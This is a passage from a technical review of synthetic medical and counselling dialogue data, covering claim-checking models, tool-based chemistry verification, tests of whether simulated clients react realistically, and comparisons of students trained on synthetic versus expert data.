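| Inspection by one or more models (AQuilt, ReasonMed) | A source text or an answer key, plus what the models learned in training | Incomplete or badly reasoned answers | False beliefs the models share |

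None of the four has a separate test for whether a source is current.

### A small model trained to read evidence

Med-V1 has only three billion parameters, so it is small enough to check millions of claims. Jin and colleagues trained it on a synthetic dataset called MedFact-Synth. They sampled a million PubMed articles and had GPT-4o-mini write two claims for each, one that the article supports and one that it refutes. A search program then found the ten most relevant articles for each claim, giving about 20 million claim-article pairs.

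GPT-4o-mini scored each pair from −2 (the article strongly contradicts the claim) to +2 (it strongly supports it). When a claim's articles got mixed scores, Llama-3.3-70B and o3-mini also scored the pairs. A pair stayed in the dataset if at least two models gave the same score and the third was no more than one point away. About 1.5 million pairs remained, each with one model's explanation.

To test the labels, three annotators with biomedical training scored 100 of these pairs independently, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final score for each. The synthetic labels matched that score in 74 cases, compared with 54, 57 and 69 for the individual annotators.

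That result doesn't show that the labels are better than human annotation in general. With only 100 pairs, the gap between 74 and 69 could easily be chance. The sample was also drawn after the consensus filter had removed the pairs on which the models disagreed most, which were probably among the hardest. If the same rate held across the dataset, about 390,000 labels would differ from the human consensus. Many of the differences would be small, since 87 of the 100 labels matched when the annotators' scale was reduced to support, neutral and contradict.

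The voting may have contributed little, since Llama alone matched the consensus in 73 cases, one fewer than the panel. But this comparison also used only filtered pairs, and Jin and colleagues didn't train a version of Med-V1 on a single model's labels.

They did test the two stages of training separately. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of medical claims with human labels.

| Starting model | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
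|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.1% | 72.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.5% | 72.9% | 73.2% |

Models much larger than Med-V1, including GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%. Almost all of Med-V1's gain came from imitating the synthetic examples. Its true error rate is probably lower than 27%, because two annotators reviewed 200 of its apparent mistakes and found that in 139 cases its answer was defensible or the claim was too unclear to judge.

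A model's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how many of its flags will be right. Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 statements from clinical guidelines, and it flagged about 5% as contradicting their sources. Annotators reviewed 100 of the flagged statements and found that only 32 were real misattributions. The causes of the other flags included unclear statements, abstracts that omitted the relevant detail, and model errors. The flags can help someone decide which citations to examine first, but a filter that automatically removed every flagged statement would discard about two other statements for each real misattribution.

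GPT-4 did better in Wu and colleagues' test, where it read the cited web pages. It agreed with the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs of claims and sources. That was slightly higher than the average agreement between individual doctors, but a majority view is more consistent than one doctor's, so it was easier for GPT-4 to match.

### Calculations instead of opinions

In chemistry, a program can often determine whether a claim is correct. For example, it can calculate warfarin's molecular mass from its structure, so a second model doesn't need to judge the first model's figure.

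For ChemOrch, Huang and colleagues divided RDKit, a program for working with molecules, and PubChem, a public database of compounds, into 74 small functions. ChemOrch splits a question into steps, chooses functions, and writes and runs a script for each. If a script fails, a model uses the error message to repair the script, and consults the software's documentation if repeated attempts fail. ChemOrch then checks whether the results are enough to answer the question and searches the web if they aren't.

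The researchers removed these parts one at a time. Without the repair step, the failure rate for tool runs rose from 18% to 47%. The final check caught another 13% of incomplete outputs. Pruning the function list reduced the average number of functions per answer from 1.58 to 1.24 without reducing overall success.

On 120 questions about chemical names and properties, a model judge marked 75% of ChemOrch's answers correct, compared with 22.5% for GPT-4o without tools. Four doctoral students in computational chemistry reviewed 400 of ChemOrch's responses to a wider range of questions. Of the responses they could assess, they judged 85.14% factually correct.

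Errors remained partly because the model sometimes ignored a correct tool result that conflicted with what it had learned in training. A developer can catch some of these cases with a program that compares the figures in the final answer with the tool's output. Input errors are harder to repair, because if the model enters a molecule's structure incorrectly, every later calculation may run perfectly and still give an answer about the wrong molecule.

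Fine-tuning on 500 ChemOrch examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on chemistry reasoning questions from 13.9% to 29.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 24.6% to 38.0%. These results don't show how much of either gain came from the tools, because Huang and colleagues didn't train comparison models on answers written without them.

A medical pipeline could use similar tests for dose limits, unit conversions and listed drug interactions. A program could confirm that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, but it could not determine how to explain this to a patient who has already taken both.

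### When the writers also inspect

AQuilt turns raw text, such as a legal document, into questions, reasoning and answers. Ke and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to generate these, mostly on examples from DeepSeek-V3. They then trained an add-on for the same model to score its output from 1 to 5, using scores from DeepSeek-V3. By default, the system discards examples that score 1 or 2.

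To test this filter, they trained Llama3-8B on different datasets of equal size. The averages below cover reading comprehension, Chinese school and university subjects, and legal translation.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method, with low-scoring examples removed | 46.18 |
| No filter | 45.06 |
| Written without the reasoning step | 44.64 |
| Only low-scoring examples | 44.06 |

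The scores carry some information about quality, but filtering added only about one point, and none of these three tasks was medical. The inspector sees the original text, so it can detect an answer that contradicts that text. If the text itself is wrong, the inspector has no other source to check it against, and it may also have learned DeepSeek-V3's mistakes.

ReasonMed starts from about 195,000 medical exam questions. Three models each wrote three explanations per question. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, was also given the correct answer and checked all nine explanations. If at least five passed, Qwen chose the best two. If two to four passed, GPT-4o-mini improved the best two using Qwen's objections. If fewer than two passed, OpenAI's o1 wrote new explanations. This process produced 370,000 examples.

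The answer key makes it easy to catch an explanation that reaches the wrong conclusion. It doesn't help much with false statements in an explanation that reaches the right one, because the checker doesn't consult any medical sources. The key is also expert data that came with existing exam questions, so a pipeline that generates its own cases wouldn't have one.

GPT-4o scored 1,000 of the explanations before and after GPT-4o-mini corrected them, and the average rose from 7.37 to 8.17 out of 10. Some of the increase may reflect length, because Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for an exceptionally comprehensive explanation and asked GPT-4o to reward completeness. They acknowledge that their checkers and scorers may share biases. They didn't train a student on unchecked explanations, so the checker's effect on the student is unknown.

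### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

An invented example shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose a teacher model writes 10,000 claims, of which 800 (8%) are false. An independent checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. A second checker wrongly flags true claims at the same rate, but it picked up many of the teacher's errors in training and catches only 30% of the false claims. The developer deletes every flagged claim.

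| Result | Independent checker | Checker with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| False claims removed | 640 | 240 |
| True claims removed | 460 | 460 |
| False claims left | 160 | 560 |
| All claims left | 8,900 | 9,300 |
| Share of remaining claims that are false | 1.8% | 6.0% |

With the second checker, the developer loses 460 true claims to reduce the error rate from 8% to 6%. More checkers help only if they catch different mistakes. Another independent checker with the same rates would reduce the 160 remaining errors to 32, but one that missed the same claims as the first would remove none.

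Checking with a model from another developer may help, but two models can learn the same outdated dose from the same websites. Giving the checker a current guideline addresses the problem more directly, because its verdict then depends less on what it learned in training. Wu and colleagues found no significant sign that GPT-4 favoured its own answers when it compared claims with web pages. The guideline should also be independent of the source the writer used, because if both models use the same faulty guideline, the checker will confirm the error.

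Planted mistakes may be easier to catch than natural ones, so developers also need to measure the catch rate on the teacher's own mistakes. They can do this by having experts check a random sample of accepted claims. In the example, a sample of 500 would contain about nine false claims with the independent checker and about 30 with the other.

### What no reference settles

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. Automatic checkers have made the most progress on the first two.

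Local practice is one reason a well-supported answer can still be wrong for a patient. A guideline may recommend a same-day blood test that a rural patient can't get. The warfarin patient may need a particular clinic's phone number and its rules for missed doses. A developer can add that clinic's documents to the checker's sources, but the answer may then be wrong for patients at other clinics.

Guidelines also disagree. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended that women start regular mammograms at 40, but the NHS in England first invites women between 50 and 53. A checker could approve dialogues that give either age, each with a real, current citation. A student trained on both might then give patients inconsistent advice. Someone has to choose which guideline applies, or have the doctor in the dialogue explain the disagreement.

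Tacit judgement is harder still to check. An experienced doctor may notice that a patient has played down a fall, and ask about it again before discussing painkillers. No article covers when this patient needs a second question, so a strict checker could not verify the best line of the conversation. A pipeline that rewards only claims with references may even favour a doctor who recites facts over one who asks questions. Clinicians who correct model drafts can supply some of this judgement, but the checker should leave such lines alone even when no reference supports them.

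## Testing whether the conversations resemble real ones

A dialogue can pass every safety and fact check and still teach the wrong lesson if its client doesn't react as a real client would. If simulated clients always start to feel better around the twentieth message because the prompt asked for a hopeful ending, a student model trained on these dialogues may learn when clients improve without learning which replies helped. It might offer cheerful reassurance at message 20 to someone who is still in despair.

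Fluency checks miss this fault because every sentence may sound natural. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing quality process fidelity. A dialogue has it if the client's distress rises and falls as it does in real conversations, and if the counsellor's replies affect those changes about as much as they do in real ones.

### How clients recover in ten counselling datasets

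Gong and colleagues compared ten datasets. They used ESConv as the real reference. It contains 1,300 text chats between people with a personal problem and crowdworkers trained in peer support. Two datasets are partly real. AnnoMI consists of acted demonstrations of motivational interviewing, which helps people find their own reasons to change. PsyDial keeps real counsellors' messages, with some editing, but GPT-4o rewrote everything the clients said. Four datasets, including CACTUS, are fully synthetic and came from other teams. The researchers generated the last three themselves, producing 2,050 dialogues, some as single scripts and some with separate agents.

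GPT-5.6 Luna labelled each message with one of 38 emotions, and a fixed conversion turned each client label into a distress score from 0 to 1. Each counsellor message also had one of eight strategy labels, such as question, suggestion or affirmation.

In ESConv, 95.2% of conversations began with the client in a negative mood and 67.3% ended in a positive one. Clients typically reached low distress a little over halfway through and stayed there for only about half of their remaining messages.

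The synthetic datasets differed from this pattern in several ways, often because their prompts asked for it. CACTUS's prompts include a healthier thought for the client to reach, and 78.2% of its dialogues end positively. PsychEval's prompts require resistance and changeable emotions, and its clients' moods changed from one message to the next 51% of the time, compared with 39% in ESConv. Gong and colleagues told their simulated clients to doubt suggestions, and at most 19.5% of those conversations ended positively when separate agents played the roles.

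The researchers also sorted the distress curves into five shapes, such as early resolution and late recovery. The most common shape accounted for 30% of the dialogues in ESConv but 93% in one set written by separate agents, where clients stayed distressed. The dialogues in that set used a fairly wide range of emotions and strategies, so checking only the variety of labels would have missed the problem.

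### Whether the client reacts to the counsellor

Two datasets can have identical distress curves even if the clients react to the counsellor in only one of them. To measure the reaction, Gong and colleagues used conditional mutual information. Imagine guessing whether a highly distressed client will be calmer in their next message. Conditional mutual information measures how much it helps, on average, to know what the counsellor did in between. If X is the client's current state, Z the counsellor's strategy or emotion, and Y the client's next state, it equals

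Σ p(x, z, y) × log₂( p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) )

Suppose highly distressed clients become calmer half the time, and counsellors reply with reassurance or a question equally often. If clients become calmer after 75% of reassurances and 25% of questions, knowing which reply the counsellor gave removes 0.19 bits of uncertainty about whether the client will become calmer. If the rate is 50% after both, knowing the reply removes no uncertainty.

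The raw figure needs two corrections. Small samples produce some apparent information by chance, so the researchers shuffled the counsellors' labels among moments when clients were in the same state and subtracted the average result. Timing can also inflate the figure. If a simulated counsellor asks questions early and makes suggestions late, and the client improves late regardless, suggestions will seem to predict improvement. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only within the same fifth of the conversation, so that the shuffled suggestions still come late and the subtraction removes the effect of timing.

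The table gives the corrected figures in thousandths of a bit. One of the researchers' own datasets mixes scripts and separate agents, so it appears twice, both times labelled "baseline".

| Dataset | Who wrote it | Positive endings | Information from strategy | Information from emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | People | 67.3% | 39.1 | 19.2 |
| PsyDial | Real counsellors, model as client | 56.9% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
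| AnnoMI | People acting | 27.7% | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| CACTUS | Single script | 78.2% | 39.9 | 9.4 |
| PsychEval | Single script | 48.0% | 34.4 | 7.6 |
| Researchers' scripts, controlled | Single script | 60.8% | 14.3 | 7.3 |
| Researchers' scripts, baseline | Single script | 48.3% | 9.3 | 0.6 |
| SimPsyDial | Separate agents | 84.2% | 15.7 | 4.0 |
| PsyChain | Chain of agents | 88.2% | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Researchers' agents, controlled | Separate agents | 19.5% | 3.5 | 1.6 |
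| Researchers' agents, baseline | Separate agents | 7.2% | 3.4 | 2.7 |

Every fully synthetic dataset had significantly less information in the emotion column than ESConv, and only CACTUS and PsychEval matched it on strategy. Gong and colleagues attribute this to a single model writing both parts from a plan. When the same model writes the suggestion and the client's response, the client's "that helps" can reflect what the suggestion was meant to do. A student model could still learn from these exchanges, but it would learn which replies work on the teacher model's simulated clients, and real clients may respond differently.

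In these results, separate agents did no better overall than scripts, even though the client agent has to answer a message that another agent wrote. In the closest comparison, between the two baseline sets, the scripts carried more information from strategy, while the agents carried more from emotion. Using separate agents still makes it possible to hide facts from the doctor, but that doesn't make the client responsive.

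A low score doesn't prove that a dataset is artificial. People spoke every line of AnnoMI, yet its strategy figure is lower than those of four synthetic datasets. The type of conversation clearly affects the score, which is also a problem for the reference, ESConv. Its supporters talked about their own lives in 11.9% of their messages. This is normal among peers, but professional counsellors are taught to avoid it, so a team that wants to train one shouldn't try to match that figure.

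The emotion labels are another weak point because Gong and colleagues didn't compare them with human ones, though three models agreed fairly well on the emotions in 705 client messages (Cohen's kappa of 0.62 to 0.68). A model also translated the Chinese datasets into English before labelling, which may have blurred some emotions.

### Which prompt changes helped

If synthetic clients don't react properly, the reason may be that the prompt doesn't ask them to. To test this, Gong and colleagues wrote five additions to their single-script prompt. One was an instruction that clients shouldn't recover merely because the conversation is nearing its end. Another gave each client random circumstances, such as a problem that one conversation can't solve. A third was an instruction to let warm, well-judged replies reduce the client's distress slightly, and to let formulaic ones leave it unchanged or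 make it worse. For each measure, GPT-4o generated 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with the relevant addition.

| Measure | Original prompt | Changed prompt | ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive endings | 53% | 58% | 67.3% |
| Point at which recovery begins (0 to 1) | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Share of conversations with the most common curve | 42% | 36% | 30% |
| Share of replies using the two most common strategies | 79.8% | 78.5% | 34.6% |
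| Information from strategy (thousandths of a bit) | 7 | 13 | 39 |
| Information from emotion (thousandths of a bit) | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| Average change in distress after a reply | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.041 |

The additions improved the overall shape of the conversations but hardly changed how clients reacted to each reply. Information from strategy nearly doubled but was still only a third of the human figure, and with so few conversations the increase may be due to chance.

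The problem persisted in the more recent models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where no addition closed even 15% of the gap to ESConv on the last three measures. With the original prompt, their conversations were in some ways further from human ones than GPT-4o's were, and 72% of GPT-6.1 Sol's followed a single type of curve. A team that switches to a stronger teacher should repeat its realism tests instead of assuming the data has improved.

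### When the structure matches but the therapy doesn't

*How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 real sessions of prolonged exposure therapy with 200 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In this treatment for post-traumatic stress, the client retells the traumatic memory in detail and rates their distress every few minutes.

Turn length distinguished the real sessions from the synthetic ones better than turn-taking did. Real turns were three times as long on average and varied about seven times as much in length, because real clients sometimes speak at length without interruption. The speaker-switch ratio was almost identical, at 0.99 in the real sessions and 0.98 in the synthetic ones, but the researchers had merged consecutive turns by the same speaker in the real transcripts, which almost guarantees a ratio near 1.

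BN and colleagues also scored treatment measures such as emotional engagement and the handling of avoidance. They interpret very low p-values on seven of these as evidence that the synthetic sessions match the real ones. However, they used the Mann–Whitney test, which detects differences, so a low p-value indicates that the two sets differ. The published statistics are consistent with samples of 50 sessions from each set. If those were the sample sizes, one set scored higher than the other on emotional engagement in 98% of real–synthetic pairs, so their scores on this measure barely overlap.

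The most useful evidence came from annotators who read the synthetic dialogues for breaches of the treatment guidelines, and a licensed psychotherapist reviewed their notes. In one session, the therapist told part of the client's story for them. In others, the therapist let the client avoid the memory, or interrupted the retelling with praise such as "That's a really powerful insight", which pulls the client out of the memory that the treatment requires them to stay with. The researchers didn't count the breaches, measure agreement between annotators or review the real sessions in the same way, so the breaches may also be common among human therapists.

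### Clients who behave like assistants

General chat models tend to play very agreeable clients, probably because developers trained them to be helpful. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) saw this when they had such models play users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. Ash is made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. The simulated users agreed with the chatbot and promised healthy changes more often than real users did, and those played by GPT-4o almost never got angry with it. As a result, the chatbot appeared to make fewer mistakes than it made with real people.

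To create more realistic users, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on up to 160,000 real sessions. They then trained a detector to estimate, after each user message, the probability p that the session was real. A message's reward is the change it causes in the log-odds:

r(t) = log( p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ) − log( p(t−1) / (1 − p(t−1)) )

A message that lowers the detector's estimate from 50% to 20% has a reward of −1.39. For the messages with the lowest rewards, the simulator wrote eight alternatives, and the researchers used the detector's scores to turn them into preference pairs. They trained the simulator on these pairs, then trained a new detector on the simulator's output. They ran this process for three rounds in total.

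The table shows how well each simulator's own detector scored after ten turns (0 is chance, 100 is perfect), how often people picked the real session from a pair, and how closely simulated failure rates tracked real ones across 14 versions of the chatbot.

| Simulator | Detector's score | People who picked the real session | Correlation with real failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 80.1 | 67% | 0.53 |
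| After one round | 58.3 | 64% | 0.69 |
| After two rounds | 51.3 | 56% | 0.82 |
| After three rounds | 33.9 | 55% | 0.78 |

Someone guessing on 100 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so people could no longer reliably tell the last two simulators from real users. The detector still could to some extent, which suggests that a program can detect patterns that people miss. The correlations are harder to interpret because GPT-5 identified the failures in both simulated and real sessions, and a person who reviewed 100 sessions agreed with only 45% of the failures it had flagged.

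Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the source of the agreeableness inside the model. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real chat logs, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity for the assistant's view from its average for the user's view, and called the result the user role vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity while it writes pushes it towards behaving like a user, and a setting controls how strongly.

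At the strongest setting tested, a model judge's rating of how user-like the requests were rose from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. The simulated user also gave up on the conversation more often, in 67% of dialogues instead of 48%. But the share of dialogues in which it left at the same turn as the real user stayed at only 4.4%.

Tests with simulated maths students show why a stronger push isn't always better. The figures are percentages of student messages containing each behaviour.

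| Behaviour | Real students | Without the vector | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

The vector brought misunderstandings close to the human rate, but it also made the students too doubtful and error-prone, and their individual characters less distinct. When each simulated student had a description of a real student's writing style, the vector's strongest setting lowered similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20 out of 5. Prompting alone, with a full profile and a target message length, gave a similarity of 3.50, compared with 2.73 for the strongest setting with a basic prompt.

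Jeong and colleagues may have found a more practical use for the vector, as a warning signal. Activity in the user direction fell as conversations went on, which fits Luo and Laban's suggestion that assistant training causes some persona drift. A developer could monitor this activity and inspect dialogues where it drops sharply. But the evidence comes mainly from one small model and from tutoring and chat logs, so someone would need to test the idea on patients and therapy clients.

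### Experts and model judges

Human review is slow, so many teams use a model to judge whether their dialogues look real. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut directly in *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*. They recorded 256 conversations in which staff at a hospital cardiology department collected information from people with suspected coronary heart disease. Two agents, a patient with a persona and a doctor following a tree of required questions, then produced 9,714 synthetic versions. Three experts and DeepSeek-V2 each rated 50 real and 50 synthetic dialogues from 1 to 10 on four qualities.

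| Rater | Real dialogues | Synthetic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 9.67 to 10 | 7.51 to 8.49 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 8.78 to 9.18 | 8.40 to 9.06 |

The experts rated the synthetic dialogues up to two points below real ones where DeepSeek-V2 rated the two almost equally. Li and colleagues also report strong agreement between the experts and the model, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. A team that relied on DeepSeek-V2's ratings alone would have concluded that its synthetic dialogues were nearly as good as real ones.

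Expert scores also seem to depend on which other dialogues the experts are reading. Human raters gave the system's dialogues 9.17 to 9.56 when comparing them with dialogues from weaker versions of it. The system's dialogues looked much worse beside real ones, so expert ratings of synthetic data alone are weak evidence of realism. Simple counts can also reveal differences. The lengths of the real conversations had a standard deviation of 12.3 turns, compared with 4.5 for the synthetic ones, although every dialogue concerned the same disease.

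Experts can also be wrong about what real data looks like. In *Patient-Zero*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated patient records from medical knowledge, without starting from real records. Four physicians then read a mixture of real and synthetic records, without knowing which were which, and judged whether a person had written each one. They said yes in 75.0% of judgements on real records and 60.7% of judgements on synthetic ones. The physicians were partly judging tidiness, as they tended to attribute complete, logical records to people and messy ones to AI, although real records are often messy. The test used written records, not conversations, but a reviewer could easily make the same mistake with a patient who rambles.

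### Why realism and usefulness need different tests

Simulated conversations can be hard to tell from real ones and still be poor training data. A perfect imitation of ordinary consultations would include doctors' usual mistakes and few dangerous cases. Zhu and colleagues saw a failure of this kind when they used examples from their simulator to train three chatbots to make fewer mistakes. With real users, the share of faulty messages didn't change significantly in two of the chatbots and rose from 2.71% to 3.56% in the third. The simulator was realistic enough to predict that rise.

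Data that looks artificial can also be useful, as the results for the student trained on MAGneT's low-ranked sessions showed. Lai and colleagues found that training on their tidy synthetic records raised scores on medical exam questions about as much as training on real data. The effect also depends on the student model. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a mixture of their real and synthetic dialogues, two covered more of the required questions and the third covered fewer.

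The two sides of a conversation need different standards. The patient should be as realistic as possible, including by being confused, silent or stubborn, because the student will meet such people. The doctor should be better than the average real doctor. A doctor who always asks about bleeding might be easy to identify as simulated, but making the doctor sometimes forget to ask would make the data worse.

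### An acceptance test

A team can check its own data in five steps. It should set the pass marks before it sees any results.

1. **Find a fair reference.** Collect real conversations with the same purpose and the same kind of professional, and split them at random into two halves. The difference between the halves shows how much two real samples normally differ.
2. **Compare whole conversations.** Measure their length, when patients reveal important facts, when they become calmer, and how many leave early or unhappy. The gap between synthetic and real data should be close to the gap between the two real halves.
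3. **Swap the replies.** At 100 points in the synthetic dialogues, replace the doctor's reply with one that ignores the patient's worry, and have the model write the patient's next message again. If patients are just as reassured as before, they aren't reacting to the doctor. Unlike conditional mutual information, this tests cause and effect directly.
4. **Ask experts before using a model judge.** Give at least two experts a blind mixture of real and synthetic dialogues, and ask them to mark the lines that seem wrong and explain why. The explanations will show whether they are reacting to bad medicine or only to tidiness. Use a model judge on the remaining dialogues only if it finds a similar gap in the same mixture.
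5. **Train a small student.** Fine-tune a model on a sample of the data and test it on real cases, even if the data passed every other step.

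## Comparing accuracy after training on synthetic and expert data

Training a small student model on synthetic dialogues shows whether they are usable at all. A developer who wants to know whether they can replace expert data has to train a second student on experts' dialogues and keep everything else the same. Few published comparisons do this, and most that come close concern labels, short answers or summaries rather than simulated dialogue.

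### What to hold constant

Suppose a developer wants to know whether simulated consultations about painkillers can replace consultations written by pharmacists. The developer should train two copies of the same model, one on each set of consultations, and both sets should cover the same patients and questions. Otherwise one copy might score higher only because its training set had more warfarin cases. Pharmacists who worked on neither set should write the test, and the people rating the answers shouldn't know which copy produced them.

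The developer also has to decide what counts as the same amount of data. Equal numbers of examples show how useful one synthetic dialogue is compared with one expert dialogue. Equal spending shows which is the better purchase. With a budget B, a fixed cost F and a cost of c per dialogue, the number of dialogues is

n = (B − F) / c

If pharmacists charge $20 to write a dialogue, $6,000 buys 300. If they instead charge $2,000 to write the prompts and rules for a simulation, and each synthetic dialogue then costs $0.50, the same budget buys 8,000. Training on synthetic data could therefore give lower accuracy than training on expert data when both sets contain 300 dialogues, but higher accuracy when both sets cost $6,000.

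Real price gaps can be wider. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a preference pair at about $1.30 when a crowdworker labels it, and the cost of a synthetic pair of chat responses at about one cent. At those prices, $100 buys 76 human-labelled pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. The gap is larger still for experts, who charge more than crowdworkers.

The amount of training also affects the comparison. Brundage (2026), in *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, trained a model to find names, dates and other identifying details in vets' notes. With 1,249 real notes, the model's F1 score was 0.830. Adding synthetic notes until they made up about 90% of the set raised the score to 0.890, but the larger set also gave the model about nine times as many training updates. Brundage then trained the model for 4,000 updates on each set, repeating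 the real notes as often as necessary. The model scored 0.886 with the real notes alone and 0.865 with the mixture, so most of the apparent benefit of synthetic data had come from longer training.

Tests made by experts are still uncommon in this field. The survey *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that most studies test their models on synthetic conversations held back from the training set. A student model can do well on such a test by learning the teacher model's patterns, including its errors.

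### Length, contamination and related judges

Synthetic answers are often longer than human ones, which can raise or lower a score. Model judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, which helps a student model trained on synthetic data. Exact-match tests put that model at a disadvantage. If the expected answer is "paracetamol", the reply "paracetamol is the safer choice" is correct but scores zero. Developers can reduce the problem by limiting both student models to the same answer length.

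Test contamination, where the training data contains the test questions or close copies of them, can favour either student. Human training and test questions often come from the same source, so the student trained on human data may have trained on very similar questions. The teacher model may also have been trained on an online copy of the test and passed the answers on through its synthetic data. A search for shared word sequences will miss this if the teacher has reworded the test material. New questions from experts outside the project are a better safeguard.

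A judge related to the teacher may favour the teacher's style when it appears in the student's answers. Banerjee and colleagues generated and labelled their synthetic data with Llama and Qwen models, and used gpt-oss-20b as the judge. They also labelled 50 comparisons per task themselves. On chat responses, the judge agreed with the two human raters 72% and 76% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with the raters 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. The judge was about as reliable as a human rater, but this is a low standard on summaries because the raters often disagreed.

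### Replacing human examples step by step

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) is the best-known replacement experiment and covers four datasets for fact-checking and four for answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5 wrote a synthetic counterpart to each human example from the same source text. Ashok and May then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on training sets of a fixed size, replacing more and more of the human examples with synthetic ones. The table shows how closely the fine-tuned models' answers matched the words of the human answers (ROUGE-1, where 100 is a perfect match).

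| Synthetic share | CoQA | QAConv | FairyTaleQA | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.0 | 51.6 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| 25% | 62.0 | 48.6 | 56.1 | 71.1 |
| 50% | 54.7 | 48.7 | 55.3 | 66.6 |
| 75% | 62.1 | 50.5 | 55.4 | 70.8 |
| 90% | 60.8 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 73.0 |
| 100% | 26.6 | 45.2 | 49.5 | 64.9 |

Accuracy fell only slightly when synthetic data replaced the first 90% of the human examples, but fell a lot when it replaced the last 10%. The fact-checking datasets showed the same pattern. In training sets of 5,000, including just 125 human examples reliably improved the student model.

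Answer length may explain part of the drop on CoQA. When the share of synthetic data rose from 90% to 100%, exact matches fell from 36.2% to 13.6%, but 58.2% of the student's answers still passed a looser test, which checks whether either the student's answer or the reference answer contains the other. The student may have still found the answer but given it at a different length, a habit that a few human examples could correct. Length can't explain the fact-checking results, because the student only has to choose a label in that task. Single runs also varied a lot. In one, the CoQA score was 35.6 with 5% human data and 57.9 with only 2.5%.

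The "100% synthetic" sets also relied on people. For each new example, Ashok and May gave GPT-3.5 three human examples and specified whether the claim should be true or false. Without that instruction, about 90% of the model's claims were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the human data. A developer with no human data would probably get worse results.

To estimate what human examples are worth, Ashok and May trained students on synthetic sets of different sizes, x, and fitted a curve to their scores, y:

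y = a₀ + a₁ log(x)

They then added 200 human examples and used the curve to calculate how large a purely synthetic set would have to be to reach the new score, y*:

x* = exp((y* − a₀) / a₁)

On the WANLI dataset, the 200 human examples were worth more than 17,000 synthetic ones. At that rate, human examples are the better purchase if each costs less than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one. Small differences in score change this estimate a lot because the formula is exponential. Suppose a₀ is 50, a₁ is 3 and the synthetic set has 3,000 examples, which gives a score of 74. If the human examples raise the score to 77, they are worth about 5,100 synthetic examples, but one more point makes them worth about 8,300.

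Later work has found similar curves on other tasks. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) trained a model to spot bubbles during pipetting, using a fixed total of 2,240 images. Accuracy stayed above 99% with up to 75% synthetic images and fell markedly at 100%. In *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples* (2026), which covers medical tasks, the decline began at a lower synthetic share. Performance was mostly stable with about 45% synthetic data but worse at 68% and 91%.

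Brundage's replacement experiment shows what an average score can hide. The total number of notes stayed fixed while synthetic notes replaced real ones.

| Real notes in the training set | Test notes with at least one missed identifier | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.64% | 0.847 |
| 50% | 4.16% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 4.69% | 0.830 |
| 10% | 5.34% | 0.817 |
| 5% | 5.45% | 0.820 |

F1 fell by only about 3%, but the number of test notes that would expose someone's details rose by half, from about 137 to 204 out of 3,750. The synthetic notes were less varied than the real ones. Every synthetic note with identifying details included a person's name, whereas 24% of the real ones had only other details, such as a date. No synthetic note repeated a detail, but 15% of the real ones did. Average accuracy on medical questions could likewise hide rare but serious errors.

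### Labels

In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) ran one of the most direct comparisons of synthetic and expert data. They trained identical Qwen2.5-7B models to find four types of item in chest X-ray reports, using either expert-labelled sentences or the same number of synthetic ones. They also tried adding 30% synthetic data to the full expert set. The table gives F1 scores.

| Type of item | Sentences per set | Expert data | Synthetic data | Expert data plus 30% synthetic |
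|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy ("lungs") | 2,033 | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| Finding present ("effusion") | 1,856 | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.808 |
| Finding absent ("no consolidation") | 552 | 0.954 | 0.937 | 0.920 |
| Finding uncertain ("possible edema") | 309 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.778 |

Synthetic data came within two points of expert data for every type. The tie on uncertain findings is weak evidence, because the test had only 41 such sentences. The synthetic sentences also depended on expert work, because Mixtral generated each one from two or three similar reports that experts had labelled. A larger Qwen model then corrected the labels.

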